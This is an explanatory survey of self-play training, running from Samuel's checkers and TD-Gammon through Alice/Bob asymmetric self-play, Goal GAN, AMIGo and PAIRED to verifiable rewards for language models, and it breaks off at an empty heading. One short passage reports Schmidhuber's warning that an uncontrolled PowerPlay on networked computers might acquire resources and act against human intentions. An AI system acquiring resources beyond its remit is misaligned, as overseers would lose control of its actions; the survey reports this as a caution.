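# From Asymmetric Self-Play to Self-Play for Reasoning in Language Models

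## Self-play and the terms used to describe it

Self-play is a way of training a learning system on games or tasks that the system itself, or a copy of it, supplies. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, describe it slightly more narrowly, as an agent's interactions with copies or past versions of itself. A checkers program practised this way in the 1950s, and AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go without human games, later made the approach famous. More recent work applies it to language models, including Absolute Zero, which writes and solves its own coding tasks. Self-play appeals to researchers because it produces practice material without human labour, at a difficulty that can rise with the learner's ability, but a system that controls its own training can also train itself badly.

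### Reinforcement learning

Most self-play systems learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical score called the reward. The learning system, or agent, observes a situation and acts, and the environment returns a reward. The agent picks actions according to its policy, which in modern systems is usually a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible action. One complete run, such as a single game of backgammon, is an episode. The goal of training is to find a policy that collects as much reward per episode as possible, on average. The agent is never shown the right action, whereas in supervised learning every training example comes with the correct output.

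Policy gradient methods improve the policy directly. The agent runs a batch of episodes, and an algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters (the numbers inside it) so that the actions from high-reward episodes become more probable. Write π for the probability that the policy gave to the actions it took, and R for the reward of the episode. The adjustment then follows the average of

R × ∇ log π

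over the batch, where ∇ log π is the direction in which a small change of parameters raises that probability fastest. Most versions first subtract a baseline from R, for instance the average reward, so that actions with worse than usual results become less probable.

The same formula explains why sparse reward, where almost every episode earns nothing, makes learning slow. If R is zero in every episode of the batch, the average is also zero and the policy does not change. Suppose a robot must make 20 left-or-right choices correctly to reach a door, and earns reward only there. A robot that chooses at random will reach the door about once in a million attempts (2 to the power of 20 is 1,048,576). Even a successful attempt is hard to learn from, because a single number at the end does not show which choices mattered. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, calls this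 second difficulty by its usual name, the temporal credit assignment problem, and blames it for much of the field's lack of practical success until then.

A curriculum, which is an order and mix of tasks, typically with the easy ones first, helps with both difficulties. For example, the learner could start with a door two choices away, then three, and so on. But someone has to design the curriculum, and doing it well requires knowing what the learner can almost do at each stage. Self-play is one way to get a curriculum without a designer.

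### Equal opponents and task-setters

In symmetric self-play, two copies of one system compete at the same game, usually a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. Each copy has an opponent of about its own strength, like two friends who take up chess together and improve at a similar pace. Reward is seldom sparse, because every game that does not end in a draw has a winner, however badly both sides play.

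In asymmetric self-play, one side sets tasks and the other tries to solve them. The playground basketball game HORSE is an example. One player makes a shot from any spot, in any style, and the other must repeat it or take a penalty letter. The first player to collect all five letters loses. Players swap roles during the game, but each round has one setter and one solver.

Papers use many names for these roles. The proposer, also called Alice, the teacher, challenger, setter or conjecturer, sets tasks. The solver, also called Bob or the student, attempts them. The verifier is whatever determines whether an answer is correct, such as the hoop in HORSE. A task's solve rate is the share of the solver's attempts at it that are correct.

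Symmetric self-play needs an existing game, whose rules define what counts as winning. An asymmetric system can work in many more settings, wherever a proposer can state a task, but its designer has to decide what makes a task good. If the proposer is rewarded every time the solver fails, it can earn rewards just by setting impossible tasks. The basketball game HORSE prevents this by requiring the setter to make the shot first.

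### Checkers, backgammon and machine curiosity

Samuel (1959) reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* that a computer could learn, in 8 to 10 hours of machine time, to play better checkers than the person who wrote its program. The program looked a few moves ahead and scored the resulting positions. In the version that learned by self-play, the score was a weighted sum of 16 features of the board, drawn from a list of 38, plus a term for the difference in pieces. This version learned by changing the weights and swapping features in and out of the sum.

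Samuel split this program into two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. When Alpha won, Beta copied Alpha's weights. When Beta won, Alpha got a black mark, and after three of these the program set Alpha's leading weight to zero, a crude way to get it out of a dead end. After 28 games the program was described as "a better-than-average player", though it still could not win a standard endgame with two kings against one. Samuel judged the learning erratic and unstable, and he made several repairs. One required Alpha to win a majority of games before Beta copied its weights, so that a single lucky win was no longer enough. The second series of games ran much more smoothly, although a programming error had disabled the copying for part of it.

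Samuel fixed one scoring term by hand, which rewarded having more pieces than the opponent. He pointed out that if the sign of this term were reversed, the program would play "give-away" checkers, and learning would only make it better at giving pieces away. Self-play makes a system better at whatever the score measures, and this score came from outside the game between Alpha and Beta.

TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program of the early 1990s, used a neural network to estimate the likely outcome of a position. It played both sides, choosing each move by picking the position with the best estimate. The network's weights were random at first, so its play was too. Tesauro used temporal difference learning to handle delayed reward. After each move, the algorithm shifts the estimate for the earlier position towards the estimate for the next one. It also applies part of this correction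 to the positions before that, with a smaller share the further back they are. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next estimate. Over many games, the results gradually affect the estimates for positions closer to the opening.

A network trained on 200,000 games against itself, with only a raw description of the board as input, matched Neurogammon, which Tesauro had trained on recorded expert games and given handcrafted features. When he gave the self-taught network those features, it came close to the best humans, and version 2.1 lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. Experts also changed their standard reply to several opening rolls after seeing the program's analysis.

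Tesauro explained why backgammon suited self-play. Early games between random players lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 to 60 in normal play, but the dice and the forward movement of the pieces ensured that they ended. In a game without such features, two random players might repeat positions endlessly and never reach a reward. The dice also led to a wide range of positions. Without chance, a system training by self-play might explore only a narrow set of positions and settle on a terrible strategy that works against itself. Tesauro cited checkers and Go as games where this had already happened.

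Samuel and Tesauro worked with a given game, whereas Jürgen Schmidhuber, from 1990 on, worked on agents that choose for themselves what to learn. Such agents rely on intrinsic motivation, a reward that the learner computes from its own state, for instance for being surprised or for improving, without anyone setting a goal. External reward, such as a point for winning, comes from the environment. *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)* (Schmidhuber, 2019) reviews his early designs. In the first, one network acted and a second predicted the consequences. The second network learned to reduce its prediction errors, while the first received those same errors as its reward and so learned to choose actions whose consequences the second could not yet predict.

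This design has a well-known flaw. An agent in front of a television showing white noise can stay there forever, because its prediction errors never shrink. In 1991, Schmidhuber proposed rewarding the reduction in error instead of the error itself, so that the agent earns nothing from what is either fully predictable or purely random. This is an early form of rewarding learning progress, the measured improvement of a learner. A 1997 design was closer to self-play between a proposer and a solver. Two halves of one agent jointly composed experiments, which were small programs with a yes-or-no outcome, and bet on the outcome whenever their predictions differed. The winner took reward from the loser, so each half gained by finding experiments whose outcomes only it could predict.

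In *POWERPLAY*, Schmidhuber (2011) made inventing problems an explicit search for a new task and a modified solver together. PowerPlay accepts a pair only after demonstrating that the old solver fails at the task, that the new solver succeeds, and that the new solver can still do every earlier task. The search favours pairs that are quick to find and check, so it tends to add the easiest task that the present solver cannot do. Copying an input to an output may qualify at the start, but no longer does once the solver can copy in general. *Self-Delimiting Neural Networks* (2012) justifies letting the machine choose the task on the practical ground that human teachers generally do not know which tasks the network cannot yet solve. In *First Experiments with PowerPlay*, Srivastava, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2012) found that their network often reused parts of earlier solutions for new self-invented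 problems.

It was less clear whether such problems help with anything else, and Schmidhuber called for theory and experiments on when self-made tasks speed up solving external ones. In a section of warnings, he wrote that a general version of PowerPlay should perhaps not run uncontrolled on networked computers where it could acquire more resources, since its behaviour would keep changing in ways that are hard to predict and might at times conflict with human intentions.

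### Language models and answers that a program can check

In reinforcement learning terms, the prompt is the situation, and the language model is a policy that builds a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For some years the standard way to reward a response was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second model, trained on human preferences between responses, assigns the score. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, for a variant that replaces this reward model with a function that checks the answer. Earlier work had done the same for mathematics alone. Within a year, *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) called RLVR the de facto method in fields such as mathematics and code, where there is a true answer to check against.

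*ReSyn* (2026) describes the training loop. The trainer draws a question, the model generates several candidate solutions, and the verifier gives each correct solution a 1 and each incorrect one a 0. A policy gradient step then makes the correct solutions more probable and the incorrect ones less so. For example, if the model makes eight attempts at "What is 17 times 24?" and three end in the correct answer, 408, the average reward is 0.375. The three correct attempts score 0.625 above that average, and the other five score 0.375 below it. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used policy gradient method, rescales these differences and uses them in place of R in the formula above.

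The reward is still a single number for a long piece of reasoning. As *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) notes, every token in a response receives the same reward, whether it belongs to a useful step or a mistake. Difficulty also matters a great deal, because if all eight attempts at a question fail or all eight succeed, each reward equals the average and the question contributes nothing. With a solve rate of 1 per cent, all eight attempts fail about 92 per cent of the time, whereas at 50 per cent the eight results are identical less than 1 per cent of the time.

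The supply of problems constrains RLVR. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) describes RLVR as starting from a given collection of problems and reference answers. People have to write those problems and check the answers, which is expensive for hard material because few people can do it, and any collection is finite. The collection also becomes less useful as the model improves, because more of the problems reach a solve rate of 100 per cent and the model learns nothing more from them, while the hardest may stay at zero. A model that wrote its own tasks could in principle keep producing new ones near a useful solve rate.

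It would also lose a source of reliable rewards. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) attributes the success of RLVR to rewards that are reliable and that the policy cannot directly manipulate. For a human-written problem, that reliability depends largely on a reference answer from outside the model. A problem that the model has just invented has no such reference answer, and it may have no correct answer at all.

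The designs that try to get round this differ in who sets the task, what guarantees that it can be solved, what determines whether the answer is right, and what earns the setter its reward. In HORSE, the player with the ball sets the task and proves it possible by making the shot. The opponent's attempt succeeds if the ball goes through the hoop, and the setter gains when the opponent misses. In PowerPlay, a single search invents the task and finds a solver for it. Demonstrating that the new solver succeeds shows both that the task can be solved and that the answer is right. The search has no opponent, so it cannot be rewarded for an opponent's failure.

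## Alice and Bob, where one agent sets tasks for another

Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017) named asymmetric self-play in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*. As in the basketball game HORSE, whoever sets a task must first do it. Two policies, Alice and Bob, take turns controlling a single body, such as a character in a maze. Alice acts first. When she chooses a special STOP action, control passes to Bob, and whatever she has done becomes his task.

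The game has two versions. In the reverse version, Bob must return the environment to the state Alice found it in, so the agent must be able to undo its actions. In the repeat version, the environment resets when Alice stops, and Bob must get from her starting state to her final one. Suppose Alice picks up a key, opens a door, walks through it and turns off the light. In the reverse version, Bob has to turn the light back on, go back through the door, put the key where it was and return to Alice's starting place. In the repeat version, he has to end up beyond the door with the light off and the key moved. Bob's policy receives the current state and the state he has to reach, but not Alice's actions.

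Self-play was meant to help the agent learn a separate target task with sparse reward, such as reaching a flag in the maze, from fewer attempts. The team therefore mixed self-play episodes with episodes of the target task, which Bob performed alone. Only the target task had an external reward.

### Why Alice earns most from the simplest task Bob cannot do

The two rewards in self-play depend only on time:

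R_B = −γ t_B

R_A = γ max(0, t_B − t_A)

Here t_A is the number of steps Alice takes before she stops, t_B is the number Bob takes, and γ is a constant that scales both rewards. Alice and Bob share a time limit, t_Max. If Bob fails, t_B is the time remaining after Alice stops, t_Max − t_A.

In the maze experiments the limit was 80 steps and γ was 0.1, which gives these rewards:

| What happens | t_A | t_B | Alice's reward | Bob's reward |
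|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob takes 10 steps on a 4-step task | 4 | 10 | 0.6 | −1.0 |
| Bob fails a 4-step task | 4 | 76 | 7.2 | −7.6 |
| Bob fails a 30-step task | 30 | 50 | 2.0 | −5.0 |

Alice earns far more reward when Bob fails than when he succeeds slowly, but among the tasks he fails, she earns the most for the short ones. Substituting the rule for failure into Alice's reward gives γ max(0, t_Max − 2t_A). Each extra step she takes counts against her twice, because it adds a step to her time and removes one from Bob's. With a limit of 80 steps, a task that takes her 40 or more earns nothing, even if Bob cannot do it.

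Her best choice is therefore the quickest task that Bob cannot complete. Once he can do the 4-step task in 4 steps, she gets no reward for it, while a 6-step task that he still fails would give her a reward of 6.8. As Bob improves, Alice has to set slightly harder tasks, so her tasks form a curriculum. PowerPlay's search had a similar tendency, but here ordinary reinforcement learning trains both agents. The reward treats tasks with fewer steps as simpler, which is only a rough measure because a short task can still require great precision.

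The repeat version rules out impossible tasks, at least where the same actions always have the same results, because Alice has just shown a way to get from the start to the target. In Absolute Zero, the proposer gives no such demonstration and earns no reward for tasks that the solver never solves. The reverse version offers a weaker guarantee, because Bob may not be able to return to the start from the state Alice reached. Sukhbaatar and colleagues acknowledged that if returning from a state takes much longer than reaching it, Alice may do best to keep setting that one task.

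### The argument that Bob learns the fastest routes

Sukhbaatar and colleagues also argued that, under ideal conditions, the game trains Bob to get from any state to any other in the fewest possible steps. They made several assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the result of an action depends only on the current state and involves no chance.
- The policies are tables. Bob's has a separate entry for each pair of current state and target state, so he can change one entry without affecting the rest.
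- The starting states are random and cover the whole environment.
- Alice and Bob play the repeat version, or the reverse version in a perfectly reversible environment.

Suppose training has reached an equilibrium, where neither agent could earn more by changing only its own policy. Alice must then be earning zero. If some task gave her a positive reward, Bob would be taking longer on it than she did. But a route as short as hers exists, so Bob could earn more by taking it, and the policies would not be in equilibrium.

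Suppose next that Bob is slower than necessary between some pair of states. If Alice ever sets that task, Bob could earn more by taking the fastest route, which again contradicts the equilibrium. If she never sets it, she could earn more than zero by setting it and taking the fastest route herself, which is also a contradiction. Bob must therefore take the fastest route between every pair of states.

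The argument also assumes a generous time limit. Alice gets no reward for a task that takes her half the limit or more, so she would have no reason to expose Bob's weakness on very long routes.

In practice, a policy gradient method makes small changes to a policy instead of searching for the best one. The result then covers only tasks that Alice already sets with some probability, because small changes may never lead her to the others. The paper offers no guarantee when neural networks replace tables.

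### Five environments and a random Alice

The simplest test was a hallway of 25 positions, where the agent could step left, step right or stop. The target task was to walk from one random position to another and stop there. This is nearly identical to the self-play task, so the hallway mainly tested whether Alice produced a useful curriculum. Policy gradient training on the target task alone had few early successes and learned slowly. A count-based exploration bonus, which is extra reward for reaching seldom-visited states, helped considerably, and self-play did about as well.

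As a control, the researchers replaced Alice with a policy that moved left or right at random until it ran out of time. This random Alice gave Bob some easy practice at the start, but later held him back because he never saw long journeys. The benefit of self-play therefore depended on training Alice.

MazeBase, a set of small grid worlds, provided a harder problem. The agent started in the dark, where it could see only a glowing light switch. It had to turn on the light, use the key switch to open a door, walk through and reach a flag. The agent learned the task much faster with the repeat version of self-play than by training on the target task alone or with a random Alice. In one inspected run, Alice first touched no objects, then one, and later two and three. The random Alice never touched more than one.

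The reverse version did relatively poorly in the same maze because the light was off at the start of half the self-play episodes. When only 30 per cent of episodes began with the light off, the reverse version worked well and the repeat version did poorly. If the light is on at the start, Alice tends to turn it off, so in the reverse version Bob practises turning it on, which is the first step of the target task. In the repeat version, he gets this practice mainly when the light is off at the start.

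The team then tried probabilities from 10 to 90 per cent. With self-play, the agent needed far fewer episodes on the target task when the two were similar, and this advantage shrank as they diverged. Self-play needed no external reward, but its usefulness still depended on a choice the designers made about the environment.

The other three environments were less like toys:

- In Mountain Car, a car in a valley has to rock back and forth to build up enough speed to escape, and earns reward only when it does. Policy gradient training alone never solved the task. With self-play as 1 per cent of the training, the agent performed about as well as VIME and SimHash, two leading exploration methods. The team used only the repeat version, because rolling back down is much easier than climbing.
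- In SwimmerGather, a worm with two joints gains a point for each green apple it eats and loses one for each red bomb it touches. Neither was present in self-play, where the worm just swam around. The agent still started to earn reward on the target task well before VIME and SimHash did, although its final score was similar to SimHash's.
- In a version of the strategy game StarCraft without enemies, the agent had to mine minerals, build barracks and train as many Marines as it could in a little over three minutes. Bob succeeded in self-play if he had at least as many minerals and units of each type as Alice had left. Self-play greatly sped up learning and produced a higher final reward than a count-based bonus.

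These comparisons count only attempts at the target task and leave out self-play episodes. That makes sense when external reward is scarce, for example if a person has to judge each attempt, but not when simulation time is the limit. In one of the SwimmerGather experiments, self-play took up 75 per cent of the steps, so the agent took four steps for every one counted.

### When Alice gets stuck

Alice maximises her average reward, so she does best to find the single most rewarding task and keep setting it. When the team plotted where Alice handed over control in the swimming experiment, they found that she favoured one direction and was mostly teaching Bob to swim that way. They suggested training several Alices and penalising them for adopting the same policy.

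Florensa, Held and colleagues at Berkeley (2017) made a more serious criticism, that Alice could get stuck and leave Bob with nothing new to learn. In *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, they ran the method in a G-shaped maze, where Alice proposed starting points and Bob had to reach a fixed goal from them. Bob learned faster than an agent trained on uniformly random starting points, but then training stalled, and he failed to learn to reach the goal from more than 40 per cent of the starting points.

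They gave two explanations. First, a policy in a continuous environment commonly chooses its actions from a bell-shaped distribution with a single peak, so Alice tended to settle on one direction. Second, Bob could improve faster than Alice. If he is quicker than she is on every task she currently sets, all her rewards are zero and so is the policy gradient, which leaves her with no information about where to find a harder task.

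To demonstrate the second problem, the researchers wrote an artificial Bob who could reach the goal from anywhere within a certain radius. After 10 rounds of training, Alice had settled on a small patch just outside it. They then suddenly enlarged the radius to include that patch. Alice's reward fell to zero, but she stayed where she was. They considered making her actions more random or restarting her training, but argued that neither would be enough in a realistic case, where she would need a policy as complex as Bob's to find something he could not do.

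The jump in this Bob's ability was artificial, but Alice also got stuck in the G-shaped maze, where Bob was an ordinary learner. That failure is compatible with the successes of Sukhbaatar and colleagues, because they had divided continuous actions into a few discrete options, which lets a policy keep choosing among several directions. Both groups also observed Alice concentrating on too few tasks. *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Held, Geng and colleagues, 2018) refers readers to the maze analysis and trains a separate network to generate goals instead.

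### A robot arm that learned only from self-play

OpenAI later used Alice and Bob in a much larger experiment. In *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation*, Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated robot arm to rearrange objects on a table. Sukhbaatar's team had used self-play to supplement training on a target task, but the OpenAI team trained Bob only on Alice's goals and then tested him on tasks that people had designed and kept out of training.

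In each episode, Alice moves objects for a fixed number of steps, and their final arrangement becomes Bob's goal. Bob starts from the same initial arrangement and succeeds if he gets every object within 4 centimetres and 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of its target. Alice sets up to five goals per episode. If Bob fails one, he doesn't attempt the rest, but Alice keeps setting them. In 20 per cent of games, each agent played against an earlier version of the other, which made training more stable and reduced forgetting.

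The rewards no longer depended on time. Alice earned 1 point for a valid goal, which required her to move something without anything falling off the table. She earned 5 more if Bob failed, and lost 3 if an object ended up outside the area that the arm could reach and the camera could see. Bob earned 1 point for each object in place and 5 for completing the arrangement.

Under this scheme, Alice earns 6 points for every valid goal inside the permitted area that Bob fails, so she gains nothing by choosing the simplest one. When the team tried the original time-based reward in the same system, performance was very similar. The time term may still have been necessary in 2017, because this system gave Bob another way to learn from goals that were too hard for him.

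In the 2017 game, Alice's actions showed that a solution existed, but Bob never saw them. The OpenAI team trained Bob to imitate them, as Sukhbaatar had also done in a 2018 follow-up. Whenever Bob failed, the training program took the record of Alice's turn, labelled every step with her final arrangement as the goal, and adjusted Bob's policy to make her actions more probable. OpenAI called this Alice Behavioral Cloning.

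The team left goals that Bob had achieved out of the imitation training, because Alice might have reached them by accident and by a clumsy route. They also limited how much imitation could change Bob in each update by no longer pushing up an action's probability once it had risen by 20 per cent. *Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Robotic Manipulation through Automatic Task Generation* (2024) points out that such imitation gives Bob something to learn from even when he fails.

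The first tests used one or two blocks, and Bob learned to push, flip, pick up and stack them. For comparison, the team trained other agents directly on these tasks. Without a curriculum, an agent made no progress. With a hand-designed curriculum that gradually moved the goals further away, an agent learned to push and flip a single block. With a second curriculum that slowly added more picking up and stacking, an agent learned nothing. Even with the two combined, an agent did not learn to pick up or stack blocks, although the researchers had spent much time improving these baselines.

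Alice also found goals that the researchers had not thought of, such as lifting several blocks at once, or building a tower and steadying it with a joint of the arm. Bob eventually learned to achieve these too.

The team then removed parts of the method one at a time. Without imitation, Bob completely failed every test task. The agents with hand-designed curricula had no Alice to imitate, so the order and variety of her goals cannot alone explain Bob's advantage over them. For this robot, the curriculum worked only when Bob also learned from a demonstration of each goal he had failed. Other changes did less harm. Including demonstrations of goals that Bob had already achieved made flipping unstable, and setting one goal per episode instead of five made learning slower and less steady.

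A larger version trained on up to 10 objects of many shapes and used 256 GPUs per policy instead of one. Bob could then carry out many tasks with objects he had never handled, including setting a table and solving simple puzzles. He still had trouble trapping rolling balls between cylinders, nesting the curved pieces of a toy rainbow, and stacking more than three blocks in the right order.

The paper's claim that the goals were discovered "without any human priors" is too strong. People chose to treat goals with an object on the floor as invalid and to penalize goals outside the camera's view. These constraints were light compared with designing a whole curriculum, but they kept Alice from earning points with goals that were awkward for uninteresting reasons.

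The method also requires a world that resets exactly, because Bob has to start where Alice did. The team therefore trained entirely in simulation and left physical robots to future work. Because Alice sets a task by doing it, she can only set goals she is able to reach, even if only by luck. But setting tasks this way solves three problems that Sukhbaatar and colleagues listed as difficult in general: how to generate tasks, how to describe them to the solver, and how to keep them at a suitable level of difficulty. A proposer that only names a goal has to solve these problems another way.

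## Goal GAN, AMIGo and PAIRED, generators trained to set goals

Goal GAN, AMIGo and PAIRED replace Alice with a neural network that sets a goal or designs a whole environment without acting in it. Alice's demonstration showed that a task was possible. Without such a demonstration, the network can propose impossible tasks, so its training has to discourage them.

### Goal GAN and goals of intermediate difficulty

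Held and colleagues wanted a single policy that could reach any point in a space, such as every position in a maze. The solver gets a reward of 1 if it comes close enough to the goal in time, and 0 otherwise. They measured its ability by coverage, its average probability of success over all the goals. An untrained solver never reaches most of them, so practising on random goals teaches it little.

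The team therefore trained the solver on goals of intermediate difficulty, meaning a solve rate between 0.1 and 0.9. To save effort, they estimated the rate from the solver's latest training attempts, which numbered at most four for most goals. With so few attempts, the exact limits hardly matter, and a goal qualifies if the solver reached it sometimes but not always.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) then produces more goals of this kind. Its generator turns random numbers into samples, and its discriminator learns to tell these samples from real examples. The generator learns to make samples that the discriminator classifies as real.

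In Goal GAN the samples are goals, and the real examples are goals of intermediate difficulty from the previous round. Goals that turned out too easy or too hard serve as negative examples. Write D(g) for the discriminator's output on goal g, and y for its label, which is 1 for intermediate difficulty and 0 otherwise. The discriminator minimises the average of

y (D(g) − 1)² + (1 − y) (D(g) + 1)²

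over the labelled goals, plus the average of (D + 1)² over the generator's own goals. It thus learns to output 1 for useful goals and −1 for everything else. The generator minimises the average of D² over its goals, which pulls the discriminator's output on them up from −1 towards 0. It earns nothing when the solver fails, and so has no incentive to propose impossible goals.

Training starts from positions that the untrained solver happens to reach. In each round, the solver practises on goals drawn two thirds from the generator and one third from earlier rounds, so that it does not forget how to reach the old ones. The program then labels the goals and updates the GAN. It also adds random noise to the generated goals, which lets them spread to new areas.

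The main experiment used a simulated ant, a four-legged robot with eight joints, in an open square and in a U-shaped maze. Goal GAN learned faster than all four baselines. Uniformly random goals did very badly. When the researchers added a penalty for distance from the goal, the ant learned to stay still. Asymmetric self-play and SAGG-RIAC, an older method that divides the space of goals into regions, did better but still learned more slowly than Goal GAN, even though the comparison did not count Alice's practice. In a simpler maze with several routes, where the solver was a moving point, coverage rose from 1.4 per cent after the first round to 98 per cent after 100.

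Only about 20 per cent of the ant's goals in the U-shaped maze were of intermediate difficulty at any stage. Still, Goal GAN performed nearly as well as a method that took far more work, drawing goals at random and testing each one before use. A version that trained the GAN on every attempted goal, whatever its label, learned more slowly.

Other groups had more trouble with Goal GAN. *Automated curricula through setter-solver interactions* (2019) reports that a reimplementation matched a rival method on a simple location-finding task, but its results were less consistent because adversarial training was unstable, and it was less effective on complex tasks. *It Takes Four to Tango* (2022) reports that Goal GAN did well where most goals were about equally hard and did poorly where some regions were much harder than others.

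### AMIGo and a threshold that rises

Goal GAN's generator receives only random numbers, so it cannot fit its goals to a particular layout. This is harmless in a fixed maze, but if the walls and doors move in every episode, a goal that was useful in one episode may be unreachable in the next.

In *Learning with AMIGo*, Campero, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2020) instead gave the proposer, or teacher, a view of the environment at the start of each episode. They tested the method in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds with keys, doors, chests and balls. The teacher picks a tile, and the solver, or student, has to change what is on it, for example by stepping onto it, picking up a key or opening a door.

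The student earns more the sooner it succeeds. The teacher's reward depends on a threshold of t* steps:

- +0.7 if the student reaches the goal in t* steps or more
- −0.3 if the student takes fewer steps or never reaches the goal

Let q be the probability that the student reaches the goal but needs at least t* steps. The teacher's average reward is then 0.7q − 0.3(1 − q) = q − 0.3. The teacher receives −0.3 for an impossible goal, the same as for a trivial one, whereas Alice's reward was highest when Bob failed. The teacher's reward is highest for goals that the student always reaches but never in fewer than t* steps. As in Alice's game, the number of steps is a proxy for difficulty.

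The threshold t* rises by one each time the student reaches ten goals in a row that each take it more than t* steps. The student gets faster with practice, so the teacher has to find goals that take longer. In one run on the hardest task, the teacher began with nearby tiles, moved on to goals in other rooms and behind doors, and finally chose goals that required the student to move obstacles.

Campero and colleagues mixed this practice with the real task, such as finding the key to a locked room and reaching a ball inside. They compared AMIGo with ordinary reinforcement learning, four methods that reward curiosity, and asymmetric self-play. On three tasks of medium difficulty, AMIGo did about as well as the best curiosity methods. On three harder ones, its average rewards were 0.54, 0.44 and 0.17, where the maximum is just under 1. The best alternative scored 0.23 on the first of these, and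 none earned any reward on the other two. AMIGo's results varied widely between runs, and only one run in five solved the hardest task.

Asymmetric self-play earned no reward on any of the six tasks, although Campero and colleagues checked that their implementation could learn simpler ones. They used only the reverse version, in which Bob has to undo what Alice did.

AMIGo also depended on two bonuses in the teacher's reward. The teacher earned one whenever the student completed the real task and the other for choosing tiles whose contents changed from one episode to the next, which steered it towards things like doors and keys. Without either one, the agent solved only the two easiest tasks. It also did badly when the researchers replaced the sharp threshold with a smoother reward. One smooth version solved the two easiest tasks and another solved none, because the teacher settled on goals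 that did not help with the real task.

Later that year, *BeBold* (2020) reported solving the 12 hardest MiniGrid tasks with a new exploration reward and no curriculum, so a goal-setting teacher was not necessary to solve them.

### PAIRED and the problem of impossible mazes

Goal GAN and AMIGo choose goals within a given environment. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) trained a network to build the environment itself. They called the problem unsupervised environment design, in which people specify what can vary and an algorithm chooses the particular environments, or levels, for training. In their main experiment, the designer network placed the solver, the goal and up to 50 blocks on a 13 by 13 grid.

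Minimax training aims to produce difficult levels by rewarding the designer when the solver fails. The name comes from the designer minimising the score that the solver tries to maximise. A designer trained this way tends to build impossible mazes, because the solver might get through any maze that has a route to the goal, and walling off the goal guarantees a score of zero. The solver learns nothing from these mazes. Placing the blocks at random avoids this incentive but rarely produces anything like a maze.

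Dennis and colleagues proposed rewarding the designer for regret instead, which is the gap between the best score attainable on a level and the solver's score. The best attainable score is usually unknown, so they trained a second agent on the same levels and used its score in place of the best one. They called this agent the antagonist, the solver the protagonist, and the method PAIRED. "Ally" is a clearer name for the antagonist, because it is on the designer's side.

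Both agents attempt each maze several times. The estimated regret is the ally's best score minus the solver's average. Reinforcement learning then updates all three networks and trains the designer to increase this estimate.

A small example shows the difference from minimax training. In these mazes, with a limit of T steps, an agent scores 1 − 0.9 M/T if it reaches the goal at step M and 0 if it fails. Suppose the limit is 100 steps and both agents always solve the easy maze in 10. The ally solves the learnable maze in 40 steps, and the solver also takes 40 but succeeds in only one attempt out of four.

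| Maze | Ally's best score | Solver's average score | Minimax designer's reward | PAIRED designer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.91 | 0.91 | −0.91 | 0 |
| Learnable | 0.64 | 0.16 | −0.16 | 0.48 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The minimax designer gets the most reward from the impossible maze, and the PAIRED designer from the learnable one. The bonus for speed also favours simple mazes. If the solver always fails, the PAIRED designer's reward is 0.82 for a maze that the ally solves in 20 steps and 0.64 for one that takes the ally 40. Like Alice, this designer gets the most reward from the easiest task that the solver cannot do, and has to make harder ones as the solver improves.

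In the experiments, PAIRED's mazes grew more complex, and its solver learned to complete longer routes than solvers trained on random or minimax levels. The researchers then tested the solvers on layouts that people had designed and that were not used in training. The PAIRED solver completed Labyrinth in 40 per cent of trials and Maze in 18 per cent. The minimax solver completed Labyrinth in 10 per cent of trials and never completed Maze, and the solver trained on random levels completed neither.

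The PAIRED experiments also included a simulated one-legged hopping robot, with a designer that could push on its joints. Once the minimax designer could push at full strength, the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there. With PAIRED, the task remained possible, and the robot coped better with changes in mass and friction.

Regret removes the reward for impossible mazes, but a designer that starts out making them may not learn to stop. In an alternative version, the designer network went through the grid square by square and could fill any number of squares. The longest routes that agents learned to solve averaged about 2 steps, compared with about 15 in the main version. The researchers explained that the untrained designer made mostly impossible mazes. Both agents score zero on these, so the designer also scores zero and learns nothing about how to make a better maze.

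### What minimising regret guarantees

Dennis and colleagues proved that, under ideal conditions, PAIRED gives the solver a minimax regret policy, which makes its largest regret on any level as small as possible. The proof treats the designer and the ally as one team in a zero-sum game against the solver. At equilibrium, the team maximizes the solver's regret, and the solver's policy keeps that maximum as low as possible.

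A further theorem shows that such a policy succeeds on every solvable level if two conditions hold. Some single policy must be able to solve all of these levels, and the score gap between the worst success and the best failure must be larger than the spread of scores within either group.

To see why, call this gap C. A policy that succeeds on every solvable level has a regret below C on all levels, because its score and the best attainable score are either both success scores or both failure scores. A policy that fails a solvable level has a regret of at least C on that level, so it cannot have the smallest worst-case regret.

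The scores in the maze experiments do not meet the second condition, because successes range from 0.1 to almost 1, while a failure scores only 0.1 less than the slowest success. A policy could fail a very long maze, where even the fastest route scores 0.2, and still have a smaller worst-case regret than one that solves every maze but takes a slow route in some. The bonus for speed, which leads the designer to start with easy mazes, therefore also weakens the guarantee.

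The argument also holds only if the ally and the designer act as a perfect team. If they do not, an equilibrium only ensures that the solver does at least as well as the ally on every level, because the solver could always copy the ally. If the ally is weak, both may still fail a maze that a better agent could solve. Training is also not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

### When the estimate of regret goes wrong

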